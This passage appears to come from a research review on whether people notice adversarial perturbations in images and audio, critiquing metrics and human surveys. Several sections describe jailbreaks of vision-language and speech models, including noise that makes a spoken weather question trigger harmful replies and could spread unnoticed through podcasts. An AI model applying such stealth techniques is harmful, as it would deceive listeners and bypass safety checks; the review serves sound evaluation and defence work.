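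Khanmohammadi and colleagues are more cautious about a smaller change. They studied systems that accept a model's answer only if its confidence is high enough. Their attack leaves the answer unchanged but raises the model's confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in right ones. At 8/255, the altered pictures averaged an SSIM of 0.892 and an LPIPS of 0.067.

To put these scores in context, they also measured two ordinary edits, saving the picture as a high-quality JPEG and trimming it by two pixels before stretching it back to size. They concluded that the attack makes a small change, which people who look closely can see in a minority of pictures, and they made "no claim of invisibility".

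| Pictures | L∞ limit | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.998 | 34.2 dB | not reported |
| Li and colleagues | 16/255 | 0.990 | 28.2 dB | not reported |
| Li and colleagues | 32/255 | 0.963 | 22.5 dB | not reported |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.892 | at least 30.1 dB (calculated from the limit) | 0.067 |
| JPEG at quality 95, same study | none | 0.967 | not reported | 0.006 |
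| Two-pixel crop and resize, same study | none | 0.696 | not reported | 0.074 |
| M-Attack, an earlier attack, as measured by Kwak and colleagues | 16/255 | 0.742 | 28.6 dB | 0.228 |

How perceptible the attack seems depends on which ordinary edit it is compared with. Its LPIPS is about eleven times the JPEG copy's but slightly below the crop's. The crop scores much worse than the attack on SSIM, mostly because cropping slightly shifts the picture's details, so a better score than the crop's is weak evidence that nobody will see the noise.

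Some of the attacked pictures were distorted more than the averages suggest, with an LPIPS as high as 0.385 or an SSIM as low as 0.666. An attacker who needs to go unnoticed would have to avoid using those pictures.

Li and colleagues' pictures also went slightly over their limits. The largest measured changes were 9, 17 and 33 levels, each one level more than allowed, possibly because of rounding when the program saved the files. The extra level makes no practical difference to visibility. Khanmohammadi and colleagues checked all 120,000 of their saved pictures and found none over the limit.

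### Why the smaller change can have the worse SSIM

The SSIM scores in the table seem contradictory at first. Changes of up to 8 levels scored 0.892 in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' study, while changes of up to 16 levels scored 0.990 in the other. The amount of noise can't explain this, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues' pictures are closer to their originals by PSNR, at 30.1 dB or more against 28.2 dB.

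Part of the explanation is that the same noise lowers SSIM much more in smooth areas than in detailed ones. Suppose that the noise is unrelated to the picture and leaves the average brightness of a patch unchanged. If s is the standard deviation of the original pixel values in that patch, and r is the standard deviation of the noise, then

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2s^2 + C}{2s^2 + r^2 + C}$$

The constant C keeps the fraction stable when both deviations are small, and is usually about 58.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. With r = 8, the most that a limit of 8/255 allows, a patch of clear sky with s = 3 scores 0.54, while a patch of leaves with s = 40 scores 0.98. Two collections of photographs can therefore get quite different average scores under the same attack, depending on how much sky, wall or skin they contain.

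Resolution affects the score for a similar reason. In an enlarged photograph, a patch seven pixels wide covers less of the scene and usually varies less, so noise of the same strength lowers the score more.

Researchers also calculate SSIM in different ways. Sen and colleagues used patches seven pixels wide and weighted every pixel in a patch equally. Khanmohammadi and colleagues calculated the score separately for each colour channel. Li and colleagues, whose attack needs only one altered picture for many different requests, don't state their settings or how many pictures they measured.

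With s = 70, the formula gives 0.998, 0.990 and 0.964 for the noise levels that Li and colleagues report at the three limits, almost exactly their published SSIM values. Pixel values can vary that much across an entire high-contrast photograph, but they rarely do within a small patch. Li and colleagues may therefore have treated the whole picture as a single patch, in which case faint grain on a clear sky would barely lower the score. This inference rests on only three numbers, and an unusual choice of picture could also have contributed.

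The results for M-Attack support the same conclusion. Kwak and colleagues measured an SSIM of only 0.742 for it, although its PSNR was almost the same as Li and colleagues measured for their own attack at 16/255. In the formula, that SSIM gives s = 10, which is much more plausible for small patches. M-Attack's noise may also have a different pattern, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the calculation method.

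An SSIM of 0.990 is therefore weak evidence that a picture is visually indistinguishable from its original. SSIM can still help rank attacks within one study, where the pictures and the program stay the same. Li and colleagues used it this way to compare their attack with an earlier one at 16/255. Both attacks scored 0.990, so theirs achieved a higher success rate without a lower SSIM.

### Attacks without a fixed limit

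The usual limits may be only loosely tied to what people see. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues set no maximum on how much their attack could alter an image, though they wanted the changes to be as unobtrusive as possible. The attack is meant to protect privacy. The owner of a photograph marks a region, and the program alters the picture so that a vision-language model no longer reports the object there, although people can still see it.

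They then compared this version with two L∞ limits, 20/255 and 0.2 (51/255), on BLIP2-T5 and Instruct-BLIP. They took the 0.2 limit from the "strong" setting of an earlier study.

| L∞ limit | SSIM, BLIP2-T5 | SSIM, Instruct-BLIP | LPIPS, BLIP2-T5 | LPIPS, Instruct-BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/255 | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 0.2 | 0.804 | 0.638 | 0.175 | 0.387 |
| None | 0.893 | 0.864 | 0.097 | 0.127 |

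The pictures scored better with no limit than with a limit of 0.2, on both measures and both models. The tighter limit of 20/255 gave the best scores but made the attack less effective. The models still reported the hidden object in 31% and 40% of the pictures, compared with 6% and 11% with no limit.

The result is less surprising given that 0.2 is a very loose limit, more than three times 16/255. A limit also doesn't make a search minimize visible change, and this search had no term for visibility. It reduced the model's use of information from the marked region and stopped once the model no longer reported the object. Image quality therefore depended on how much the search had changed the image by then, and a search without a limit can stop early.

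Removing the limit can also reduce picture quality. In the same study, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues ran an older attack, PRM, both with its standard limit and without one. Removing the limit lowered PRM's average SSIM from 0.986 to 0.670 on LLaVA and from 0.987 to about 0.78 on the other two models.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute their result to texture. In their sample pictures, the changes stood out in uniform areas and were harder to see in detailed ones. They suggest that the acceptable amount of change varies by region, so a high limit for the whole picture can permit conspicuous noise where people notice it most.

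## Experiments on whether people notice altered images

A norm measures how much a picture has changed, regardless of where the changes fall. In 2019, Sen and colleagues tested whether any norm could still predict what people notice. Later researchers have mostly used simpler surveys, in which people look at a series of pictures and say which ones have been altered. The results vary widely even for the same budget. At 8/255, people flagged more than 80% of the altered pictures in one survey and 27% in another.

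### Increasing a change until it shows

If people noticed a change whenever its p-norm reached a certain value, any two changes that were only just noticeable in the same picture would have the same p-norm. Sen and colleagues used changes that make this easy to check. Each one moves s of the picture's values by the same number of levels, a, always towards the middle of the 0-to-255 scale so that no value runs off the end. For any p above zero, the norm of such a change is

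$$\|v\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}$$

Two changes that affect equally many values have the same s. If one of these norms determined what people notice, both changes would become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. A single pair that becomes noticeable at different values of a therefore rules out all these norms. The L0 norm fails because it ignores a.

The experiment tested ten kinds of change on photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square. Eight followed the formula and altered between one and all 268,203 of a photograph's colour values, either in red only or in all three colours. The altered pixels were scattered, grouped in a solid rectangle or placed around the animal's eyes. The other two kinds were noise from standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD).

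Participants started from the unaltered photograph and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time. They could also step back, and they submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. For the eight formula-based changes, anyone who saw no difference at 128 steps could give up, and many did when only one value changed. Four extra trials checked attention by showing a picture that stayed the same until step 20 and then suddenly became very noisy. Sen and colleagues discarded anyone whose answer was more than two steps from step 20 in any of these trials, which left 42 of the 68 people they had recruited online.

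| Picture and change | Values changed | Median just noticeable change, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, scattered red values | 288 | 62 |
| Cat, red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Cat, 8×12 rectangle in all colours | 288 | 35 |
| Cat, 101×101 square in all colours | 30,603 | 12 |
| Panda, scattered red values | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda, scattered pixels in all colours | 288 | 31 |
| Panda, 101×101 square in all colours | 30,603 | 6 |
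| Panda, whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |

The first two rows show that p-norms do not reliably measure how noticeable a change is. Both changes affect 288 values, but participants needed a change of 62 levels to notice it when the values were scattered, and only 37 when they were around the eyes, where people tend to look. If the true thresholds were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. The panda picture gives a similar result for colour, and it also shows that a change to part of a picture can be easier to see than the same change to all of it. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

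Half the participants could see the panda's square at 6 levels, and half could see the cat's scattered dots at 60 levels. An L∞ limit of 8/255 would allow the square but not the dots.

SSIM failed the same kind of test, and so did distances between a neural network's internal representations. For the macaw, the network distance at the threshold was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD noise. This supports the earlier objection to LPIPS, which relies on such distances.

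To find the best approximation, Sen and colleagues pooled the just noticeable versions of each photograph and looked for the measure that varied least among them, which was the 3-norm. This may be because L2 gives too much weight to the area of a change, while L∞ gives it none. For the cat's rectangle and square, when both are just noticeable, the square is 3.5 times as large as the rectangle in L2, but the rectangle is 2.9 times as large as the square in L∞. In the 3-norm they differ by a factor of only 1.6.

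But the 3-norm still varied considerably, and it can't explain the result for the eyes. The ranking also depends on how they compared the measures. They divided each distance by the size of the whole photograph under the same measure, which favours measures that give just-noticeable changes a small size relative to the photograph. They also left out the trials in which people gave up, so the least visible changes weren't counted.

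The published medians also give a rough threshold for ordinary adversarial noise. For FGSM on the panda, the median total change was 1,068,581 levels, or about 4 levels per value, so half the participants noticed the noise at about half the usual limit of 8/255. The noise was unusually easy to notice because participants knew that a change was coming and could go back to the original. Sen and colleagues point out that a real inspector may not have the original. Each key press also showed a new version of the picture, so participants may have noticed a flicker that nobody would see in a single image. Each participant also decided how sure to be before submitting a picture, so the thresholds reflect caution as well as eyesight.

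### Separating eyesight from caution

A survey needs both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate to show whether people can tell altered pictures from clean ones, because someone who calls every picture altered has a rate of 100% on both. Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d prime").

The calculation assumes that every picture gives the viewer some impression of having been altered, and that the strength of this impression varies from picture to picture along a bell curve. An alteration moves the curve up by d′ standard deviations. The viewer says "altered" whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off. If D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

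$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(D) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a standard bell curve. A cautious viewer has lower D and F than a suspicious one, but they get the same d′ if their eyesight is equally good. The formula gives no finite d′ when either rate is exactly 0 or 1. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which applies d′ to people telling AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the response count and 1 to the total.

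A d′ of 0 means the viewer can't tell altered pictures from unaltered ones at all. If half the pictures are altered and the viewer's cut-off lies midway between the two curves, the viewer is right 69% of the time at a d′ of 1 and 84% of the time at a d′ of 2.

### Two surveys at 8/255

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people. They first showed each participant an unaltered picture and one altered at 8/255, then another unaltered picture and one altered at 1/255, to make clear that some changes would be hard to see. Participants then judged 50 images, each 224 pixels square, consisting of ten bird photographs shown unaltered and with changes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

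Participants almost always missed the smallest changes. They flagged most pictures at 4/255 and above, and more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful.

The false-alarm rate appears only as a point on a chart, so d′ can't be calculated exactly. But participants nearly always let pictures altered by 1/255 pass, and these look almost the same as clean ones, so they probably let most clean pictures pass too. If the false-alarm rate was between 10% and 20%, a detection rate of 80% gives a d′ between 1.7 and 2.1.

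Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested whether people could notice alterations made by M-Attack-V2, a successor to M-Attack that fools closed models more often. Participants saw 50 pictures in random order, half of them altered, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The paper reports separately how often they labelled altered and clean pictures correctly, and the last three columns below are calculated from those rates.

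| Limit | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Right answers | Right answers expected with a midway cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 60% | 67% |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 70% | 82% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the altered pictures at 16/255 passed the human check even though participants knew to look for changes. But participants hardly ever called a clean picture altered, so they must have been very cautious about reporting changes. If they had been less cautious, they would have judged about 82% of the pictures correctly with the same ability to see the changes.

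The detection rates also understate the difference between the two limits, because doubling the budget doubled d′ but raised detection by only about half. These estimates are imprecise, particularly at 16/255, where the false-alarm rate of 2% means one mistake in 50 clean pictures, the number judged by two participants. That rate had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across groups of participants, and shifting it by that much in either direction would put d′ anywhere from 1.6 to 2.5.

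Caution therefore explains part of the gap between the two surveys, but probably not all of it, because at 8/255 Redgrave and Czajka's participants still seem to have been about twice as sensitive as those of Zhao and colleagues.

### One budget, different attacks

Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks, all limited to 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack. All 40 were altered, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to select the 20 that looked most altered.

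| Attack | Share of its pictures selected | Root-mean-square change, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 14.5 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.3 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 11.2 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 9.2 |

These percentages can only rank the attacks; they are not detection rates. Everyone had to choose 20 of the 40 pictures, so the four figures average 50% however visible the changes were, and without any clean pictures there is no false-alarm rate. People picked AnyAttack's pictures nearly three times as often as M-Attack's, although both attacks had the same L∞ budget. The L2 norm doesn't explain the ranking either, because SSA-CWA's changes were slightly larger than AnyAttack's by that measure.

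Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, found similar differences among attacks on software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Online workers first saw an untouched face and a heavily altered one, then marked each of ten faces as altered, unaltered or impossible to tell. Eleven workers judged each face, and the researchers used the majority answer.

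The study's ε is not on the same scale as 8/255, but its values can be compared with each other. At ε = 16, the majority judged about 55% to 64% of the faces correctly for three of the attacks and 95% for the fourth, Square. Square always uses its whole budget, while the others stop as soon as they succeed, so its changes were about twice as large in L2. Size was not the only factor, because the majority was right on 60% of the faces when Square had a slightly smaller budget and an L2 norm of 10.0, but on 82% for another attack, NES, with an L2 norm of only 9.1.

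A majority vote makes people look more perceptive than they are individually. If eleven people answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. By the same calculation, individuals who are right only about 73% of the time would produce the 95% for Square. The figures also combine clean and altered faces, so d′ can't be calculated from them.

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that no attack succeeded every time and still escaped notice, but the Bandits attack came very close. At ε = 20, it worked on 99.8% of face pairs, while the majority of viewers did little better than chance, at 54%.

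The gap can be even wider for patch attacks, which change only a small part of the picture. *IAP* (2025) reports a test in which 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean and altered pictures side by side. They picked out the altered one in 94.5% of pairs for an older method, but in only 4.2% for the paper's own attack, which accounts for visibility when placing and shaping the patch. Participants could also answer that both pictures looked clean, so a score far below the 50% expected from guessing left or right means that they rarely noticed a change.

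### Why the surveys disagree

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tests noise meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face from a few photographs. Volunteers saw pairs of high-resolution portraits, one original and one altered, and tried to identify the altered one. At 4/255 they did no better than chance. At 8/255 they were right 60.8% of the time, which is worse than people did in either of the two surveys at that limit.

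With pairs, the share of right answers is Φ(d′/√2), because the viewer compares two impressions that each vary. This puts d′ at about 0.39.

| Study | Pictures | Task | Result at 8/255 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Birds, 224×224 pixels | Judge each picture after seeing examples | More than 80% flagged | Probably 1.7 to 2.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Photographs from the 2017 contest | Judge each picture | 27.4% flagged | 0.88 |
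| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | High-resolution portraits | Pick the altered picture from a pair | 60.8% right | 0.39 |

The only study in the table that offered a direct comparison with the original has the lowest d′, even though having the original should make an alteration easier to find. Something else about the portraits or the noise must have outweighed that advantage. How people compare the images may also matter. Sen and colleagues' participants, who could step back and forth between versions of the same picture, noticed changes of about 4 levels.

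The type of attack is one likely reason for the differences, since visibility varied so much among attacks with the same budget. Resolution is another, because screens often resize pictures. Enlarging a small picture also enlarges the grain of the noise, and shrinking a large photograph averages neighbouring pixels. Averaging four pixels halves the noise if it is unrelated from one pixel to the next. Researchers who recruit participants online usually can't control which screens the participants use.

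The studies also used pictures of different subjects. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues noticed that alterations were easiest to see on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin. Photographs of birds often have similarly smooth areas, such as a plain sky or a blurred background, which may have helped Redgrave and Czajka's participants notice the alterations.

Those participants had also seen an example of noise at 8/255 before they started, and each bird appeared five times, once without noise. They could learn what the noise looked like and, to some extent, compare a picture with their memory of the clean version. No published survey has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

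These results give some support to the limits that Schlarmann and Hein chose for pictures shown to an honest user. At 1/255, people almost always miss the change. At 4/255, the results vary by study. Most people flagged the bird pictures, but nobody could reliably pick out the altered portraits. The 16/255 limit in *VisInject* is harder to defend as imperceptible. A d′ of 1.85 means attentive viewers can often see the difference, even with an attack whose noise is less conspicuous than most.

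### What a warning does

The participants in these surveys knew they were looking for alterations. An honest user who uploads a picture from the internet normally has no such warning. A warning can improve people's sensitivity by making them look more closely. It can also lower their threshold for flagging a picture, so that they flag more pictures, both altered and unaltered.

The cut-off matters a great deal in everyday use, where almost every picture is clean. Suppose someone sees a thousand clean pictures a week and will tolerate only one false alarm a week. If they can tell altered pictures from clean ones as well as Zhao and colleagues' participants could, the formula for d′ predicts that they will flag about 11% of altered pictures at 16/255 and 1.4% at 8/255. These figures are rough because they rely on the far end of the bell curve, where the study has no data. They also assume that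 the person examines every picture as closely as someone taking a survey. Published detection rates are therefore likely to be much higher than the rate at which unwarned users would notice an attack.

This weakens one of Redgrave and Czajka's arguments for concentrating on smaller changes. They suggest that even untrained operators could usually identify the cause of a failure at 8/255. But their participants had been shown examples, and four out of five of the pictures they saw were altered. An operator who had seen no examples and met such noise once a year might not recognise it.

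Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, surveyed 127 people using pictures with an L∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13/255. They began by asking whether participants knew what an adversarial example was. Those who didn't were more "paranoid", apparently meaning that they were more willing to believe a picture had been altered. The question itself may have made them suspicious.

Participants can also become more suspicious during a test. In the patch experiment in *IAP*, a few participants said that both pictures in a pair were altered, which the researchers attribute to suspicion built up over repeated comparisons. A survey that reports only detection rates would count some answers based on suspicion as real detections.

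### Attacks without a size limit

Some attackers set no norm limit and make larger changes that are meant to look natural, such as recolouring a wall. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard procedure for testing whether people notice such changes and applied it to six attacks. Three recolour the picture, and three redraw it using diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

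Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The program drew the pictures at random from a large collection, so participants usually did not see both versions of the same photograph. Six extra pictures served as attention checks.

| Attack | Method | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, altered pictures | Mean rating, real pictures |
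|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Recolouring | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | Recolouring | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference doesn't show that a change is invisible, because a small or careless study will often miss a real one. They instead used an equivalence test, which assumes that real and altered pictures get different ratings and counts an attack as imperceptible only if the data show that the mean ratings are within 0.2 points of each other. All six attacks failed the test, with gaps between 1.1 and 2.7 points. Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove that people noticed the changes, but these gaps were many times the permitted margin.

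The ratings of the real photographs also changed, although the photographs came from the same collection each time. Participants trusted them less, and took longer to finish, when AdvPP or ACA had made the altered images. Subtle alterations seem to have made people doubt all the images, which would raise the false-alarm rate in a yes-or-no survey.

Two features of the design probably made the attacks seem easier to notice than they would be in use. The classifier had been trained to resist small changes, so the attacks had to make large ones. The researchers also excluded 117 people who picked out the edited picture in fewer than five of six practice pairs, and 104 who failed a colour-vision test. Some of them were probably inattentive, but others may have been poor at spotting alterations, and an attacker's audience includes such people.

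The experiment also gives more reason to distrust automated scores. A combination of seven standard measures of image quality ranked NCF first, although people rated its pictures as the most obviously modified. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the same pictures and did better on the more conspicuous attacks, but it recognised only 29% of the pictures from AdvPP, the subtlest attack, as altered.

### When a change sways people's own answers

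A perturbation can also affect what people think a picture shows. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 38 people saw pictures for about a fifteenth of a second and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The researchers had computed the perturbations on ten image classifiers, after adding a layer that imitates how the eye blurs the edges of its field of view. They used a limit of 32/255, which is large enough to notice, so that the perturbations would be more likely to affect people.

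Participants made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with clean ones. Any noise might have had that effect, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but no longer lined it up with the picture. The flipped versions caused fewer mistakes. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane altered so that classifiers would label it a dog. They chose the perturbation's target label more often than chance would predict.

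A largely overlapping team repeated the work with smaller changes and no time limit. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), participants compared two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 levels, and each of the three main experiments had nearly 400 participants.

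In one experiment, both versions of each picture were altered, each towards a different category, and the researchers changed which category they asked about between rounds. For example, one version of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants' choices depended on the category named, so they can't simply have been picking the less distorted picture. With a perturbation of 2 levels, they chose the version altered towards the named category 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A neural network that had not been used to compute the changes did so 85.3% of the time.

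The effect is small, but it appeared in all three experiments, at a quarter of the usual 8/255 limit. It also shows that people can be affected by a change they don't report. This matters little for recognizing what a picture shows, because people made few mistakes when naming the contents of pictures altered by up to 16 levels. Veerabadran and colleagues worry more about weak influences spread over a large population, such as a photograph of a politician altered to look more trustworthy, but they did not test anything of that kind.

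Other researchers disagree about how closely people's reactions to adversarial images resemble those of machines. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), found that people could often predict which label a machine would give, even for patterns resembling television static. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. They report that agreement fell to near chance when they controlled which images and answers people saw. Many of the images in this dispute were synthetic patterns or were obviously altered, so the findings bear only indirectly on the small changes that Veerabadran and colleagues studied.

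## Experiments on whether people notice altered audio

Researchers published listening tests with three recent audio attacks on aligned models, using 41 people in total, compared with 330 in Redgrave and Czajka's picture survey. Only one of the three asked people to tell an altered recording from a clean one. The other two asked whether people could understand the speech, which they can often do despite obvious noise.

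### Why SNR is a poor guide to hearing

The SNR compares only total power, so it does not reflect when the noise occurs or which frequencies it contains, both of which affect whether a person hears it.

Timing matters because of masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds hard to hear, mainly at nearby frequencies, while it lasts and for a moment afterwards. Suppose someone speaks for half of a recording and is silent for the other half, and an attacker adds the same hiss to one half or the other. The SNR is the same either way, but speech may mask much of the hiss, while nothing masks it in the silence. Frequency matters too, so a deep voice does little to hide a high whistle.

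The ear is also most sensitive to sounds at a few thousand hertz (cycles per second) and hears poorly near the ends of its range, at about 20 Hz and 20,000 Hz (20 kHz). *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes an alteration that adds a pure tone either below 20 Hz or above 20 kHz, with an amplitude of 0.1 on a scale where a recording's values run from −1 to 1. A tone of amplitude A has a power of A²/2, so this tone's power is 0.005. Speech with a root-mean-square (RMS) value of 0.1 has a power of 0.01, so the SNR would be only 3 dB. A tone that strong would be a piercing whistle at 3 kHz, but hardly anyone would notice it outside the range of hearing.

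Attackers who alter a file often can't use those high frequencies. A digital recording stores frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, and speech models commonly use audio sampled 16,000 times per second, so they receive nothing above 8 kHz. Attackers then have to keep the noise faint or rely on masking.

Playback volume also affects whether people notice the noise. Turning a recording down weakens the speech and the noise equally, so the SNR stays the same, but the noise may drop below the background sound of the room.

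### Hiding noise under speech

People who attacked speech recognition programs, which turn speech into text, took masking into account early on. In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made such a program transcribe recordings as sentences of their choice. Lea Schönherr and colleagues proposed psychoacoustic hiding the same year, and Yao Qin and colleagues published another attack meant to be imperceptible in 2019. Psychoacoustic hiding replaces the single limit for a whole recording with many separate ones:

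$$N(t,f) \le M(t,f) \quad \text{for every time } t \text{ and frequency } f$$

N is the power of the added noise at a given time and frequency. M is the masking threshold, the most power that noise can have there before a typical listener hears it over the original recording. A program estimates M from the recording, much as an MP3 encoder does to determine which details of a song to leave out. Noise kept below M can have a lower SNR than plain hiss and still be harder to hear, because loud speech masks most of it.

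The threshold describes a typical listener and assumes a certain playback volume. People with good hearing or a louder speaker may still notice the alteration, and only a listening test can show whether they do.

### Faint noise on a harmful question

Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *SpeechGuard* that attacks on aligned speech models didn't need such refinements, because very faint noise was enough. They recorded 15 people reading 180 harmful questions and saved each question at two sampling rates. With full access to the models' parameters, they then attacked four models they had trained at Amazon to answer spoken questions.

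The attack succeeded on 93% to 97% of the recordings that each model had originally answered safely, at average SNRs of 62 to 68 dB. An attack counted as successful if the language model Claude 2.1 judged the reply unsafe and relevant. Random noise at SNRs of 30 or 60 dB succeeded on at most 7.3% of the recordings, even with three tries each.

Peri and colleagues report no listening test, but a simple calculation supports their description of the changes as "barely perceptible". If the speech reaches a listener at 70 dB, noise that is 62 to 68 dB weaker arrives at 2 to 8 dB, which is much quieter than the background noise in even a quiet room. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the background noise at 36 to 38 dB in their experiments for *Sirens' Whisper*. Most people would therefore probably not hear the added noise.

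Noise this faint is easy to disrupt. When Peri and colleagues added random noise at an SNR of 60 dB, slightly stronger than the attack, the success rate fell from at least 90% to between 3% and 8%. On one of the models, they also tested an attack designed to overcome stronger random noise, at an SNR of 24 dB. It succeeded 68% of the time, but its average SNR was only 10 dB, so the attack's noise had about a third of the speech's amplitude. At the same playback volume, that noise would reach the listener at a sound level of 60 dB and be very easy to hear.

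It's also unclear who would need to keep the noise inaudible. Each recording contains a spoken harmful question, which anyone within earshot would hear whether or not they heard the noise.

### A budget of 0.2 and a test of intelligibility

A jailbreak for models that accept speech, revised in February 2026, has a clearer reason for concealment. The recording contains an ordinary question about the weather, but added noise makes the model answer a harmful request instead. The jailbreak's designers suggest that such recordings could spread through podcasts or popular videos without listeners knowing what they do.

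The attack requires full access to the model and has two stages. The first finds a harmful reply that the model can be made to produce in its own words. The second searches for a change to the weather question that makes the model give this reply. This search should be easier with the model's own wording than with a sentence written by someone else.

The designers tested five open models, with a default L∞ budget of 0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1. The success rate depended heavily on the judge. On JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average was 46% with StrongREJECT (a scoring method that uses a language model), 59% with a text classifier, and 75% with Llama Guard (a safety filter made by Meta). On AdvBench, another set of requests, the StrongREJECT average was 70%.

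They also tried larger budgets on one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The second column below gives the calculated worst SNR each budget allows, assuming speech with an RMS value of 0.1.

| L∞ budget | Worst-case SNR | Success, StrongREJECT | Success, Llama Guard | Mean STOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −6 dB | 87% | 91% | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | −9.5 dB | 65% | 83% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | −14 dB | 83% | 91% | 0.59 |

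A larger budget did not make the attack more successful. The drop at 0.3 is probably due to chance. All the percentages match a sample of 23 requests, in which the difference between 87% and 65% is only five requests. But the speech became less intelligible, according to STOI, as the budget grew.

In the worst case, the attack changes every value in the recording by the full budget. With a budget of 0.2, the noise would have twice the amplitude of the speech, and the SNR would be 20 log₁₀(0.1/0.2), or about −6 dB. This is a calculated limit, and the real noise may have been much weaker. If its values were spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, for example, the SNR would be about −1 dB. For an SNR of 20 dB, at which people can still easily hear many kinds of noise, the RMS change would have to be 0.01, a twentieth of the budget.

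The designers did not publish an SNR, but their STOI scores suggest that the changes were substantial. The average score at the smallest budget was 0.70, whereas an unaltered copy would score 1. The designers still describe the altered waveforms as visually indistinguishable from the original and suggest that the noise can evade human detection. They base this suggestion partly on plots of the sound, which are poor evidence of what a person would hear.

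They also recruited six listeners from outside the research team. Three listeners judged each clip, hearing it once through headphones in a quiet place. They were asked to concentrate on the content and answer yes or no to the question "Does this audio sound like 'How's the weather today?'" The reported recognition rate was 100%, even at the larger budgets.

This result shows that people could recognise the sentence, but not whether they noticed anything wrong with the audio, because a listener who hears the sentence through loud static should still answer yes. The test was also easy to pass. The question told listeners which words to expect, and people can often make out a sentence in poor audio once they know what it is. The test also didn't include a different sentence or a clip too noisy to understand, so someone who answered yes every time would also have scored 100%.

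The findings therefore support the claim that the alteration preserves the content, but whether the attack could spread through podcasts, as suggested, depends on whether the recording makes listeners suspicious. To test that, researchers could play listeners a mix of clean and altered clips without mentioning the expected sentence, then ask whether anything sounded unusual. This would give both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

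### Rating speech from 0 to 10

Song and colleagues also used listeners to set a limit based on intelligibility. Their benchmark, AJailBench, contains 1,495 jailbreak prompts read aloud by synthetic voices. A program alters the recordings in up to seven ways, for example by changing the pitch or speed, cutting out a moment of sound, or adding rain, music or a car horn. Most of these changes would be easy to hear. The researchers aimed to preserve each prompt's meaning so that a harmful reply would show a real weakness in the model.

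Three undergraduates with relevant expertise rated 150 clips on a scale from 0 (completely masked by noise) to 10 (completely clear). The clips came from 15 rounds of random alterations, ten from each round, and each round added its alterations to those of the previous rounds. Song and colleagues do not say how the raters played the clips.

Rating clips on this scale is very different from detecting an alteration. A clip gets 8 points if the noise is noticeable but does not hinder understanding, and even a score of 9 allows slight background noise. A set of recordings could therefore have a high average score even if listeners heard noise in every one.

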